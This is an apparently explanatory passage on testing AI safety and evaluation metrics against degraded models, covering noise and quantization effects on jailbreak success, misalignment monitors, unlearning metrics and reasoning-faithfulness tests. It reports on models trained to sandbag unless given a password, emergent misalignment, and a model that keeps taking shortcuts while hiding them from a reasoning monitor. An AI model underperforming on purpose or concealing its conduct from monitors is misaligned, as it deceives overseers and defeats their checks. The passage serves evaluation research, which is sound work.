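On a safety benchmark, damaging a model can raise its rate of harmful answers by weakening the refusals it learned in safety training, or lower that rate by destroying its ability to write a usable answer of any kind. If the judge counts only usable harmful content as a successful attack, a model that produces only gibberish gets an attack success rate of zero, the same as a model that refuses every harmful request.

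### Two effects in one score

In this invented example, a tester sends the same 100 harmful requests to a model at each of five rising doses of weight noise.

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 8 | 12 | 19 | 11 | 2 |
| Coherent answers | 100 | 98 | 90 | 40 | 5 |
| Harmful answers as a share of coherent ones | 8% | 12% | 21% | 28% | 40% |

The harmful share of the coherent answers rises at every dose of noise, so refusal seems to weaken throughout. But the rank correlation between the dose and the number of harmful answers is −0.30. A tester who looked only at that figure might conclude that noise makes the model slightly safer, or that the benchmark doesn't respond to damage.

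The count shows how much harm the model could do in its present state, which at the fifth dose was very little. The share comes closer to measuring refusal, but it is based on fewer and fewer answers. At the last dose it is two out of five, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%. The fourth dose is better evidence, because 11 out of 40 gives an interval of about 15% to 44%.

Discarding incoherent answers also changes which requests count. Noise may ruin more harmful answers than refusals, because a harmful answer can take a page and a refusal only a sentence. The measured share of harmful answers would then be too low. It could also be too high, if the requests that still get coherent answers are the ones the model was most likely to answer before noise was added.

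A tester can calculate how much this selection could affect the count of harmful answers. At the fourth dose, 60 answers are incoherent. If they had been readable, any number of them might have been harmful, so the total could have been anywhere from 11 to 71. At the second dose, the range is only 12 to 14. Mild doses therefore give the clearest evidence about refusal, and the tester should report the number of incoherent answers at every dose.

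### Three judges and the same damage

Liu and colleagues measured attack success on HarmBench requests in three ways. HarmBench's own classifier checks whether a reply fulfills the request. Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, checks whether the reply is unsafe. The third method, from the older benchmark AdvBench, counts an attack as successful unless the reply opens with a familiar refusal phrase.

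The table shows the effects of adding noise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations. The dose is the size of the noise relative to the standard deviation of the activations.

| Activation noise | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary tasks | 67.8% | 65.0% | 60.6% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| Attack success, HarmBench classifier | 10.7% | 14.2% | 20.3% | 25.7% | 23.3% |
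| Attack success, Llama Guard 3 | 8.3% | 12.0% | 19.3% | 37.3% | 62.7% |
| Attack success, no refusal phrase | 13.3% | 16.5% | 23.7% | 31.5% | 56.0% |

Up to a dose of 0.08, the three judges roughly agree that the model is answering more harmful requests. At 0.12, two of them put attack success above 50%, while the HarmBench classifier puts it at 23%. The classifier's small drop from 25.7% could be chance. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that many replies were not refusals but had become too garbled to be useful. Liu and colleagues did not grade coherence, so their results cannot confirm this.

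Under the strongest weight noise, attack success on Qwen2-7B-Instruct fell from 29.7% to 24.9% when judged by the HarmBench classifier but rose from 30.7% to 39.0% when judged by Llama Guard.

The most extreme case was Qwen2 with both weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. Its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, so it could hardly predict text. Its attack success rate was 0% by the HarmBench classifier, 72% by Llama Guard and 100% by the refusal-phrase rule. The HarmBench result was 0% because gibberish doesn't carry out a request, and the refusal-phrase result was 100% because gibberish doesn't open with an apology. Llama Guard may have reacted to the harmful request instead of the reply.

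Liu and colleagues also gave Qwen2 extra safety training, which cut the intact model's attack success rate to 11.0%, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. When they quantized this safer model in the same way, its attack success rate as measured by Llama Guard was 87%, higher than the quantized original's. At this level of damage, the score no longer indicates which model had the better safety training.

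### How scoring rules treat useless answers

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, partly to stop useless answers from counting as successful attacks. A judge decides whether the model refused and grades how specific and how convincing the reply is. With both grades on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores zero, and so does gibberish, because it is neither specific nor convincing. This avoids the absurd 100% that the refusal-phrase rule gave the wrecked Qwen2. But a wrecked model still gets the same score as one that refuses everything. StrongREJECT measures usable harm, like the count of harmful answers in the invented example, and a low score is not evidence that refusal is intact.

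Research on emergent misalignment uses a coherence filter, which works more like the share. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code. Betley and colleagues, who reported it in 2025, asked the fine-tuned models ordinary questions and had a language model grade the replies.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed the same procedure. They discarded incoherent replies, refusals and replies in code, then calculated the share of the rest that scored below 30 for alignment. The filter stops gibberish from counting as good or bad behaviour, but it has the selection problem described above.

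Discarding refusals can also raise the measured rate of misalignment when the number of misaligned replies hasn't changed. Suppose that 6 of a model's 100 replies are misaligned and none are refusals, which gives a rate of 6%. If damage makes the model refuse 47 of the questions it used to answer well, and those refusals are discarded, the rate becomes 6 out of 53, or 11%. Testers who filter replies should therefore report how many they removed and why. Nghiem and colleagues also reduced the problem by choosing training settings that kept the replies coherent.

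### Quantization compared with random noise

Four-bit weights roughly doubled attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as described earlier, but on Qwen2 they left the refusal-phrase score unchanged and slightly lowered the other two scores. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, investigated why such results differ.

Kaya tested whether the rounding errors in a quantized model affect refusal only because of their size, or whether their exact pattern also matters. The test used copies of two small chat models with different errors of the same size. For each model, three copies had the real rounding errors shuffled within small groups of weights, three had normally distributed noise, and one had the real errors with their signs reversed.

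The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful answers. The Llama figures come from 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around refusal. The Qwen figures come from a separate stress test of refusal.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit quantization | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
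| 4-bit rounding errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

Four-bit quantization made one model answer harmful requests more often and the other less often, while random errors had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the signs of the rounding errors seemed to reverse both effects, although neither reversed effect was clearly different from zero by itself. Kaya concluded that the effect depends on the specific errors and not just their size. Another 4-bit format, from the program llama.cpp, produced no significant change in either model.

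Results for individual random copies varied much more than their average. On Llama, the six changes ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so a tester who made only one noisy copy could have reported a sizeable effect in either direction.

This does not necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that weight noise steadily raised attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their weakest noise raised perplexity by about 25%, whereas 4-bit rounding raised it by only about 4% in Kaya's Llama, though the two figures were measured on different text. Strong noise may weaken refusal in general, while weak noise may strengthen or weaken it unpredictably. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why weak noise has little average effect. It proves that, under idealized assumptions, a small random change to the weights barely overlaps with the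 few directions that matter to safety.

Perplexity poorly predicted changes in refusal. When Kaya applied the Llama rounding errors at half their real size, the model's perplexity hardly changed, but the share of jailbreak prompts it answered fell by 5.8 percentage points.

Four-bit Llama gave fewer harmful answers, but it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. The comparison of refusals was exploratory and needs confirming, but it suggests that the model had become more likely to refuse a style of writing, not better at recognizing harm. A benchmark with only harmful requests would not detect the extra refusals.

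The study also shows why a tester should compare rates instead of counting changed verdicts. In the stress test, 8-bit quantization changed the judge's verdict on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 10.1% for Llama. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Many replies were close to the border between refusing and answering, so a tiny disturbance could switch them from one to the other.

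The size of the result depended on the judge. For 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B in the stress test, the rise was 6.2 points by the automatic judge's labels and 19.4 points by Kaya's own (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4). Much of the disagreement concerned replies that the length limit had cut off just as they began to comply. Kaya tended to count these as harmful, and the judge tended not to.

### When noise raises a score

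Noise should lower a model's score on a test of ability, but it may raise the score of a model that is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that noise might disrupt the underperformance before it destroyed the ability. They measured this with an improvement ratio:

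improvement ratio = best score at any dose of noise / score without noise

The ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for ordinary models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models instructed, trained or given an incentive to underperform.

The ratio is hard to interpret because Tice and colleagues tried about 100 doses, with five draws of noise, and kept the best result. The range included the undamaged model, so the ratio cannot fall below 1, and luck alone can push it higher. A tester can remove this bias by choosing the best dose on one half of the questions and measuring the improvement on the other half.

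Second, a model that deliberately picks wrong answers can score worse than guessing. The ratio of 10.3 came from a multiple-choice science test. Because no score can exceed 100%, the starting score must have been below 10%. Guessing among four options gives an average score of 25%, so noise that reduced the model to guessing would have multiplied its score by at least 2.5 without revealing any knowledge.

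But guessing cannot explain every case. Mistral Large, a much bigger model, scored 66.6% on 30 school maths problems in a setting that rewarded underperformance, and two noisy copies got all 30 right. The problems were not multiple-choice, so those copies must have been able to solve them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested the method on harder cases. It used models that colleagues had trained to underperform on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 where they were not. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviations were 0.116 and 0.076, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If both distributions were roughly normal, a randomly chosen case of underperformance would have a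 higher ratio than a randomly chosen case of normal performance only about two times in three.

Taylor and colleagues concluded that the signal was unreliable and could not distinguish deliberate underperformance from an ordinary failure to elicit a model's best performance. In a degradation test, a higher score after noise therefore does not prove that the metric is faulty, because the undamaged score may not have been the model's best. It also does not prove that the model was deliberately underperforming.

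### Misaligned checkpoints as positive controls

To test whether a metric would detect a model that writes fluently but gives dangerous advice, a tester needs a positive control, meaning a model known to have this fault. Adding noise to a model does not provide one. Nghiem and colleagues built many such controls by fine-tuning four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on several kinds of data and saving checkpoints along the way. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its replies were misaligned after the coherence filter.

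The tested monitor uses a model's activations instead of its replies. It tracks seven directions in the activations, which stand for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. At each checkpoint, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction since the start of fine-tuning. They fitted a statistical model on four datasets to predict the share of misaligned replies from these seven measurements, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets.

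Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of them (1.8%) and raised five false alarms among the 251 safe ones (2.0%). The next table compares this monitor with others that used the same kind of statistical model but different inputs.

| Input | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Seven alignment directions | 1.8% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% |
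| Seven directions for style, such as humour and formality | 36.9% |
| Seven random directions | 43.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% |

The comparisons with style and random directions show that the choice of directions matters and that an arbitrary set of seven numbers would not have done as well. Training loss, the model's error on its training examples, missed nearly half of the dangerous checkpoints.

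As a matched negative control, the researchers also took a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports, wrote a harmless answer to each question, and fine-tuned separate copies of the models on each version. In Llama, harmless fine-tuning moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous fine-tuning did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across the four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. The monitor was therefore responding to more than the amount of fine-tuning.

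The 468 checkpoints in the main test came from 36 training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints in a run are much alike, so the effective sample is smaller than 468. Nghiem and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole runs, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the share of dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed. The labels came from a language model's grades, so strictly the test shows only that the monitor agrees with another metric. A second judge from a different company classified all 36 runs the same way, so the result is unlikely to be due to a quirk of the first judge.

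The monitor's good results did not carry over to every new setting. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers refitted it to that model, after which it missed 16.4%. It also failed to detect models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, because it measures change from the starting point. A positive control shows that a metric can detect a particular fault under the conditions tested, so a tester who changes the model or the training method needs to repeat the control.

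### Safety scores that track general ability

A safety benchmark may pass a test based on general damage to a model only because it tracks general ability. *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress, measured how closely a range of safety benchmarks tracked general ability. The study gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was the weighted sum of results on standard knowledge and reasoning tests that varied most across the models. It then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

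| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

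For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By this measure, the first three safety benchmarks were as closely tied to general ability as ordinary capability tests. The study suggested that knowing what is right tends to rise with ability, while behaving well may not. It advised measuring the correlation every time instead of relying on this distinction.

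The correlations suggest that general damage, such as added noise, would probably worsen a model's scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA. Its sycophancy score might improve, since a badly damaged model may be unable to work out which answer the user prefers. The sycophancy benchmark would then fail the test for the same reason as a count of harmful answers, which falls when a model produces gibberish.

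Capable models may be safer because developers with more computing power also do more safety training, so a correlation between ability and safety scores across models does not show that ability causes the safety scores. Random scores would also have a low correlation with ability, so a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures safety.

Later work makes it harder to judge a benchmark as a whole. The two R-Judge scores described earlier differed sharply in how closely they tracked general knowledge. Kaya's experiment compares damaged copies of the same model, so differences between developers cannot affect the results. The format that most reduced Qwen2.5-3B's ability to predict text did not significantly change its rate of harmful answers in the stress test, while three less damaging formats all raised it. The loss of general ability therefore did not explain the change in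 refusal for that model.

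## Unlearning and reasoning metrics: models whose right score is known

When testers add noise to a model, they know which way a score should move but not what it should be. A stronger design is to build models whose correct verdict is known in advance. Chanin did this for sparse autoencoders with artificial data. Nghiem and colleagues came close with their misaligned checkpoints, although a language model had to label them. Unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a trained model, suits this design particularly well because researchers can decide exactly what each model is trained on.

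### Two pools of models

Developers may want to remove private details, copyrighted text or dangerous instructions from a model while keeping everything else. Retraining from scratch without the material is usually too expensive, so they adjust the existing weights and then need a metric to check whether the knowledge is gone. Asking the model questions is unreliable because it may still contain facts that no longer appear in its answers. In one study, rewording the questions raised the scores of "unlearned" models as much as tenfold.

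Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 metrics of remaining knowledge. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whom no model could have read about elsewhere. The target knowledge was a tenth of the set, or 400 questions. They then trained 60 copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, half with the target knowledge and half without it, using three kinds of training data for each half:

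| 30 models with the knowledge | 30 models without it |
|---|---|
| All the authors, as questions and answers | Only the other 90% of the data |
| The same, with the target answers reworded | The other 90%, plus the target questions with wrong answers |
| The same, with the target facts as biographies | The other 90%, plus biographies of random celebrities |

The 30 models come from training on each kind of data with five learning rates and two stopping points. The matched formats prevent a metric from passing for the wrong reason. For example, a metric that merely detected biographies would score the celebrity models high too.

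The test statistic is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Dorna and colleagues call the AUC the metric's faithfulness, a word that means something else in research on written reasoning.

ROUGE, which measures how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer, had an AUC of 0.79. This means it put about 711 of the 900 possible pairs in the right order. Its weakness is that a wrong answer can still share most of its words with the reference. In an invented example, the reference is "Her father worked as a baker" and the model says "Her father worked as a plumber". Five of the six words match, but the model has the only important fact wrong.

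The standard error of an AUC of 0.79 would be about 0.06 if the 60 models were independent, but they are not fully so, because the two stopping points come from the same training run. Differences of a few hundredths between metrics therefore mean little.

### Quantization and relearning

The models in the pools either learned the facts or never saw them. An unlearned model differs from both because it learned the facts and may still hold them in a form the metric misses. The researchers therefore also ran two stress tests on the metrics, using about 400 models they had unlearned with eight methods.

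One test quantizes the unlearned model to 4 bits. This adds no knowledge, so the score should not rise. If it does, the facts were probably there all along. The test used models unlearned at a low learning rate, which changes the weights only slightly, so rounding is more likely to undo the change. The robustness score is

Q = score before quantization / score after quantization, capped at 1.

(The formula printed in the paper has the two scores the other way round, but the accompanying description makes the intended direction clear.)

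The other test trains the unlearned model on the target facts again, for a single pass. It does the same to a retain model, which has only ever seen the other 90% of the data, and compares the two:

R = rise in the retain model's score / rise in the unlearned model's score, capped at 1.

If the retain model goes from 0.30 to 0.50 and the unlearned model from 0.30 to 0.70, R is 0.5. The unlearned model's faster improvement suggests that unlearning left some of the knowledge in place.

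ROUGE scored 0.93 on quantization but 0.48 on relearning. Models that seemed unlearned according to ROUGE regained their scores roughly twice as fast as a model trained on the facts for the first time. A low ROUGE score is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the facts. Fast relearning does not prove that a model still has them either, because the model may have kept something less specific, such as the style of the answers, that makes the facts easier to learn.

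The overall score is the harmonic mean of the AUC and robustness, where robustness is the harmonic mean of Q and R. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a high score on one test cannot fully make up for a low score on the other.

| Metric | What it measures | AUC | Q | R | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How much of the answer the model can complete from its opening words | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
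| Exact memorization | Share of the answer's tokens predicted correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Preference for a correct answer over a similar wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded correct answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | ROUGE with rewording | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
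| ZLib | Error on the text, relative to its compressed size | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | Words shared with the reference | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | ROUGE after a prompt that pushes the model to answer | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Min-K | Probability of the least likely tokens | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| LOSS | Average error on the text | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
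| Min-K++ | Min-K, adjusted for the alternatives at each token | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

ZLib, LOSS and the two Min-K metrics are membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence on a text to estimate whether the model was trained on it. Three of the four separated the pools very well, but their results often changed after quantization. A test on the two pools alone would have ranked them near the top.

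### What a useless metric would score

Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean partly to penalize a metric that always gives the same number, which would be perfectly robust but useless. The penalty is smaller than it looks. Such a metric has an AUC of 0.5, not zero. If its robustness counts as 1, its overall score is

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67,

level with Min-K and above two of the other real metrics. Replacing the AUC with 2 × AUC − 1, which is zero for guessing, fixes the problem. Extraction strength still comes first after this change, but paraphrased probability drops from fourth place to the bottom, about level with Min-K++.

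The same correction matters in an extension of the test to models that handle images as well as text. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the test with 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using profiles of people paired with pictures. The table shows seven of the metrics and the corrected score.

| Metric | AUC | Robustness | Overall | Overall, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
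| BLEU | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.950 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.870 | 0.978 | 0.921 | 0.84 |
| Truth ratio | 0.814 | 0.996 | 0.896 | 0.77 |
| KS test | 0.991 | 0.804 | 0.888 | 0.88 |
| Probability | 0.924 | 0.853 | 0.887 | 0.85 |
| Fill-in-the-blank accuracy | 0.626 | 0.986 | 0.766 | 0.40 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.604 | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.34 |

The other six, in order of overall score, were GradNorm (0.873), LOSS (0.817), ZLib and the JS distance (both 0.793), Min-K (0.755) and Min-K++ (0.493).

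BLEU, another measure of shared wording, ranks first with or without the correction. The two accuracy scores look respectable before the correction, which shows that they respond little to the knowledge. They were probably robust because they change little whatever is done to the model. The KS test separated the pools almost perfectly, but it compares each model with a retain model, one trained without the data to be forgotten, which a developer who wants to avoid retraining will not have.

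The two rankings also differ on individual metrics. ROUGE scored 0.48 on relearning in the text experiment, while ROUGE-L, a version that accounts for word order, scored 0.964 in the multimodal one. The truth ratio's AUC was 0.95 in the first and 0.814 in the second. Each experiment used one model and one dataset, so a developer with a different model should build new pools instead of relying on either table.

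### Why a wrecked model looks unlearned

A model that can't answer any questions also can't answer questions about the target knowledge. For example, the simplest unlearning method that Chen and colleagues compared, gradient ascent, changes the weights to increase the model's error on the target examples and does nothing to protect its other knowledge. The resulting model scored zero on six of seven general benchmarks. In four paired examples, it left out both the answer it was supposed to forget and the one it was supposed to keep, and it often repeated itself.

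This model ranked second of ten on forgetting and first on robustness, because neither relearning nor hostile prompts recovered the target answers. Only its utility score, which measures its remaining abilities, showed the damage, falling from 0.421 before unlearning to 0.066. The study's overall score, the arithmetic mean of the three, still gave it 0.574, compared with 0.647 for the best methods. A harmonic mean would have given it about 0.17 and the best method 0.61.

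A utility requirement deals with this by excluding badly damaged models before anyone interprets their forgetting scores. The stress tests in both studies excluded every model that had lost more than 20% of its utility. The gradient ascent model had lost 84%. When Dorna and colleagues removed the requirement, the metrics became even less robust to quantization.

A model can also forget too much while keeping most of its other abilities. In the text experiments, a method called GradDiff kept 79% of the original model's utility, just short of the required 80%, and scored 0.97 on forgetting. The right target for an unlearned model is the score of the retain model, which was only 0.31. The retain model had never seen the target facts, but a model can assign a fair probability to an answer without having learned it. GradDiff had therefore made the model avoid answers that an ignorant model might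 give. It ranked first of eight methods on forgetting and utility, but last once the researchers added a privacy score that measures closeness to the retain model.

Running the forgetting score on reference models is also a useful check. In the multimodal study, the model that had learned everything scored 0.687 and the retain model 0.696, so the score barely distinguished full knowledge from none. Eight of the ten unlearning methods scored higher than the retain model. A tester who scored these two models first would have known not to read much into the differences between methods.

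### What faithful reasoning means

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating or other misconduct. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model arrived at the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. If a model copies the answer from a hint and then writes a flawless proof, the proof is unfaithful. Reasoning with an arithmetic mistake is still faithful if the model relied on the mistake.

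Nobody can read a model's true reasoning off its weights, so the older tests interfere with the text and watch the answer:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning off partway and asks for the answer at once.
- Adding mistakes inserts a wrong step and lets the model continue.
- Removing steps deletes part of the reasoning.
- Paraphrasing replaces the wording.

If the answer depended on the reasoning, a wrong step should usually change the answer. Paraphrasing the reasoning should leave the answer the same if the new wording keeps the meaning, and may change it if not.

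An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because reasoning often contains the same information more than once. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. For Kimi-K2.5 on school maths problems, it changed only 1.4% of the time. Yet the model got 96% of these problems right with written reasoning and 2% without it, so it needed the reasoning as a whole even though removing a single sentence rarely changed the answer.

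The task also affected the result. Claude Opus changed its answer after 3% of deletions on invented reviews with one clear cue, and after 35% on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. This could mean that the model's reasoning is more faithful on mixed reviews, but a simpler explanation is that mixed reviews make the answer harder to recover when a sentence is missing. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations without examples of reasoning known to be faithful or unfaithful.

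### Explanations with a known verdict

Chan and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to score such metrics against known cases. They took pairs of explanations, one more faithful than the other, and defined

diagnosticity = the probability that the metric prefers the more faithful explanation.

This score is much like the AUC between model pools, and random guessing also gives 0.5. The explanations in this study marked which parts of an input mattered. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes how random explanations served as the unfaithful ones. These are easy to produce and almost certainly wrong, but also easy to spot. A metric could score the real explanation above a random one and still rate a fluent false one as faithful.

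Zaman and Srivastava's *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extended the idea to natural-language explanations by editing the model. In one example, a model is asked "Is Rihanna a researcher?" If it answers "No" because it has stored that she is a singer, its explanation should give that reason. An explanation that mentions her album sales or the wrong occupation would be unfaithful.

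Suppose a researcher edits the stored fact so that the model treats Rihanna as a lawyer. The model still answers "No", but the faithful explanation is now that she is a lawyer. The explanation that she is a singer is true but no longer faithful. Both read equally well, so a metric that only rewards true or well-written explanations will prefer the wrong one. The test relies on the edit working throughout the model. If the old fact still influences the answer, the label is wrong and the metric may be wrongly faulted.

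### Comparing tests with expert judgement

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, used human labels instead. Two experts read more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology, and marked each one as faithful or unfaithful. The researchers then measured how well existing tests agreed with the experts, using Cohen's kappa:

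κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The averages below give equal weight to each combination of model and subject. The last two methods need access to the model's probabilities, so their results cover only the two open models.

| Method | Average κ | Combinations with κ below zero |
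|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | 0.20 | 1 of 16 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.14 | 2 of 16 |
| Removing steps | 0.09 | 8 of 16 |
| Early answering | 0.06 | 7 of 16 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 0.04 | 5 of 16 |
| Information gain (how much the question helps predict the reasoning) | 0.03 | 3 of 8 |
| Answer tracing (whether the answer grows more probable as the reasoning proceeds) | −0.10 | 7 of 8 |

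Removing steps and early answering did worse than chance in about half of the combinations, and answer tracing did so in nearly all of them. A classifier that guessed at random scored between −0.21 and 0.07, so a single result in that range is weak evidence that a method is better or worse than chance. Adding mistakes was the best of these methods, and it worked best on algebra, where each step tends to depend on the one before.

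The paper's main results use F1, which hides some of these failures. Answer tracing had an F1 of 76.2% for Llama on the biology questions, but a κ of only 0.05. As with R-Judge, a method that calls nearly everything unfaithful can get a high F1 when many cases are unfaithful.

Language models acting as judges agreed with the experts much more closely. The best judge had a κ between 0.30 and 0.67 on the logic and algebra questions. However, the judge and the experts read the same text and looked for similar warning signs, such as skipped steps and unexplained reversals, so they may have agreed only on what unfaithful reasoning looks like.

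The labels are therefore not a known truth, as the TOFU pools are. The experts could not see how a model reached its answer. They also discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle, so their high final agreement (κ of 0.81 to 0.97) overstates how clear the cases were. One piece of reasoning traced the word "coma" to the Greek for deep sleep and concluded that it was never an abbreviation. The experts marked it unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, but it contains no obvious reversal.

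### Admissions as a yardstick

Another approach is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the model admits to using it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) ranked two models by how often they did so, counting only questions where adding the hint had changed the answer. According to four language model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The researchers then checked whether metrics that did not use the admissions ranked the models in the same order.

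Three metrics differed between the models in the expected direction. One measured how uncertain the answer remains to an outside model that sees only the reasoning, and two measured how sensitive the answer is to the question and to the reasoning. A fourth metric, KL-Nec, compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to its reasoning. It should have been higher for the more faithful model, but it was significantly lower. A related metric, KL-DE, hides the question instead of the reasoning. In a separate experiment on code repair, KL-DE rose and fell with the model's certainty in its answer, so it did not measure shortcuts alone.

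A metric has an even chance of ranking two models correctly by luck. KL-Nec's reversed ranking is also weaker evidence against the metric than it would be with many models, because these two differ in size and training as well as in candour.

The model's admissions that it used the hint can serve as a measure here because the researchers knew how often the hint had changed the answer. Without that number, a fall in admissions could mean that the model used the hint less often or that it was less likely to admit using it.

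A penalty on the written reasoning could produce the second result. Suppose a model takes 50 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, and 45 of them appear in its written reasoning. If further training penalizes any mention of a shortcut, the model might still take 50, but only 18 would appear.

A monitor that counts admissions would then show a 60% drop in shortcuts, even though the model takes just as many and only discloses fewer of them. The score would improve even though the reasoning had become a worse guide to what the model was doing.

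To avoid this mistake, a tester has to identify shortcuts from something other than the reasoning, such as the model's code, and then report the share of those shortcuts disclosed in the reasoning. In the invented example, that share falls from 90% to 36%, so the score correctly gets worse.

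## Finding why a degraded model scored well and repairing the metric

A degraded model can score well for several reasons, and each needs a different repair. The table lists seven, each with its symptom, a test that would confirm it, and the usual repair.

| Cause | Sign | Follow-up test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The damage missed its target | Other measures of the same property have not changed either | Raise the dose, or score a model known to have the fault | Redo the damage and leave the metric alone |
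| The ideal score equals chance | Random answers get top marks | Score random answers at several levels of ability | Add a score for ability |
| Silence earns credit | The score improves as replies get emptier | Score a model that always declines | Also score usefulness |
| The input or architecture drives the score | An untrained network scores well | Hide the question, or re-randomize the weights | Balance the data, or compare with a control |
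| Some of many candidates match by luck | The score rises with the number of candidates | Score a random pool of the same size | Report the lead over that pool |
| Scores are near the ceiling | Intact and damaged models both get almost full marks | Compare error rates | Use harder questions |
| Something fools the judge | People reject replies that the judge marks highly | Submit fixed replies and regrade a sample by hand | Give the judge a reference answer, or replace it |

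It makes sense to check first whether the damage removed the property being measured, because a sound metric's score should not change if the property survived. The next step is to read a few dozen of the damaged model's replies, which will quickly reveal problems such as gibberish being scored as safe. Random answers, a fixed reply and blanket refusals are also quick to score because they need no model. Untrained networks and random pools take longer because the tester has to rerun the whole method on them.

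If the best of 10,000 random latents detects a concept well, the pool may be large enough to contain a lucky match, or the activations may carry the concept so plainly that almost any latent would detect it. Cutting the pool to ten latents would distinguish between these explanations, because the good result should disappear only if it came from a lucky match.

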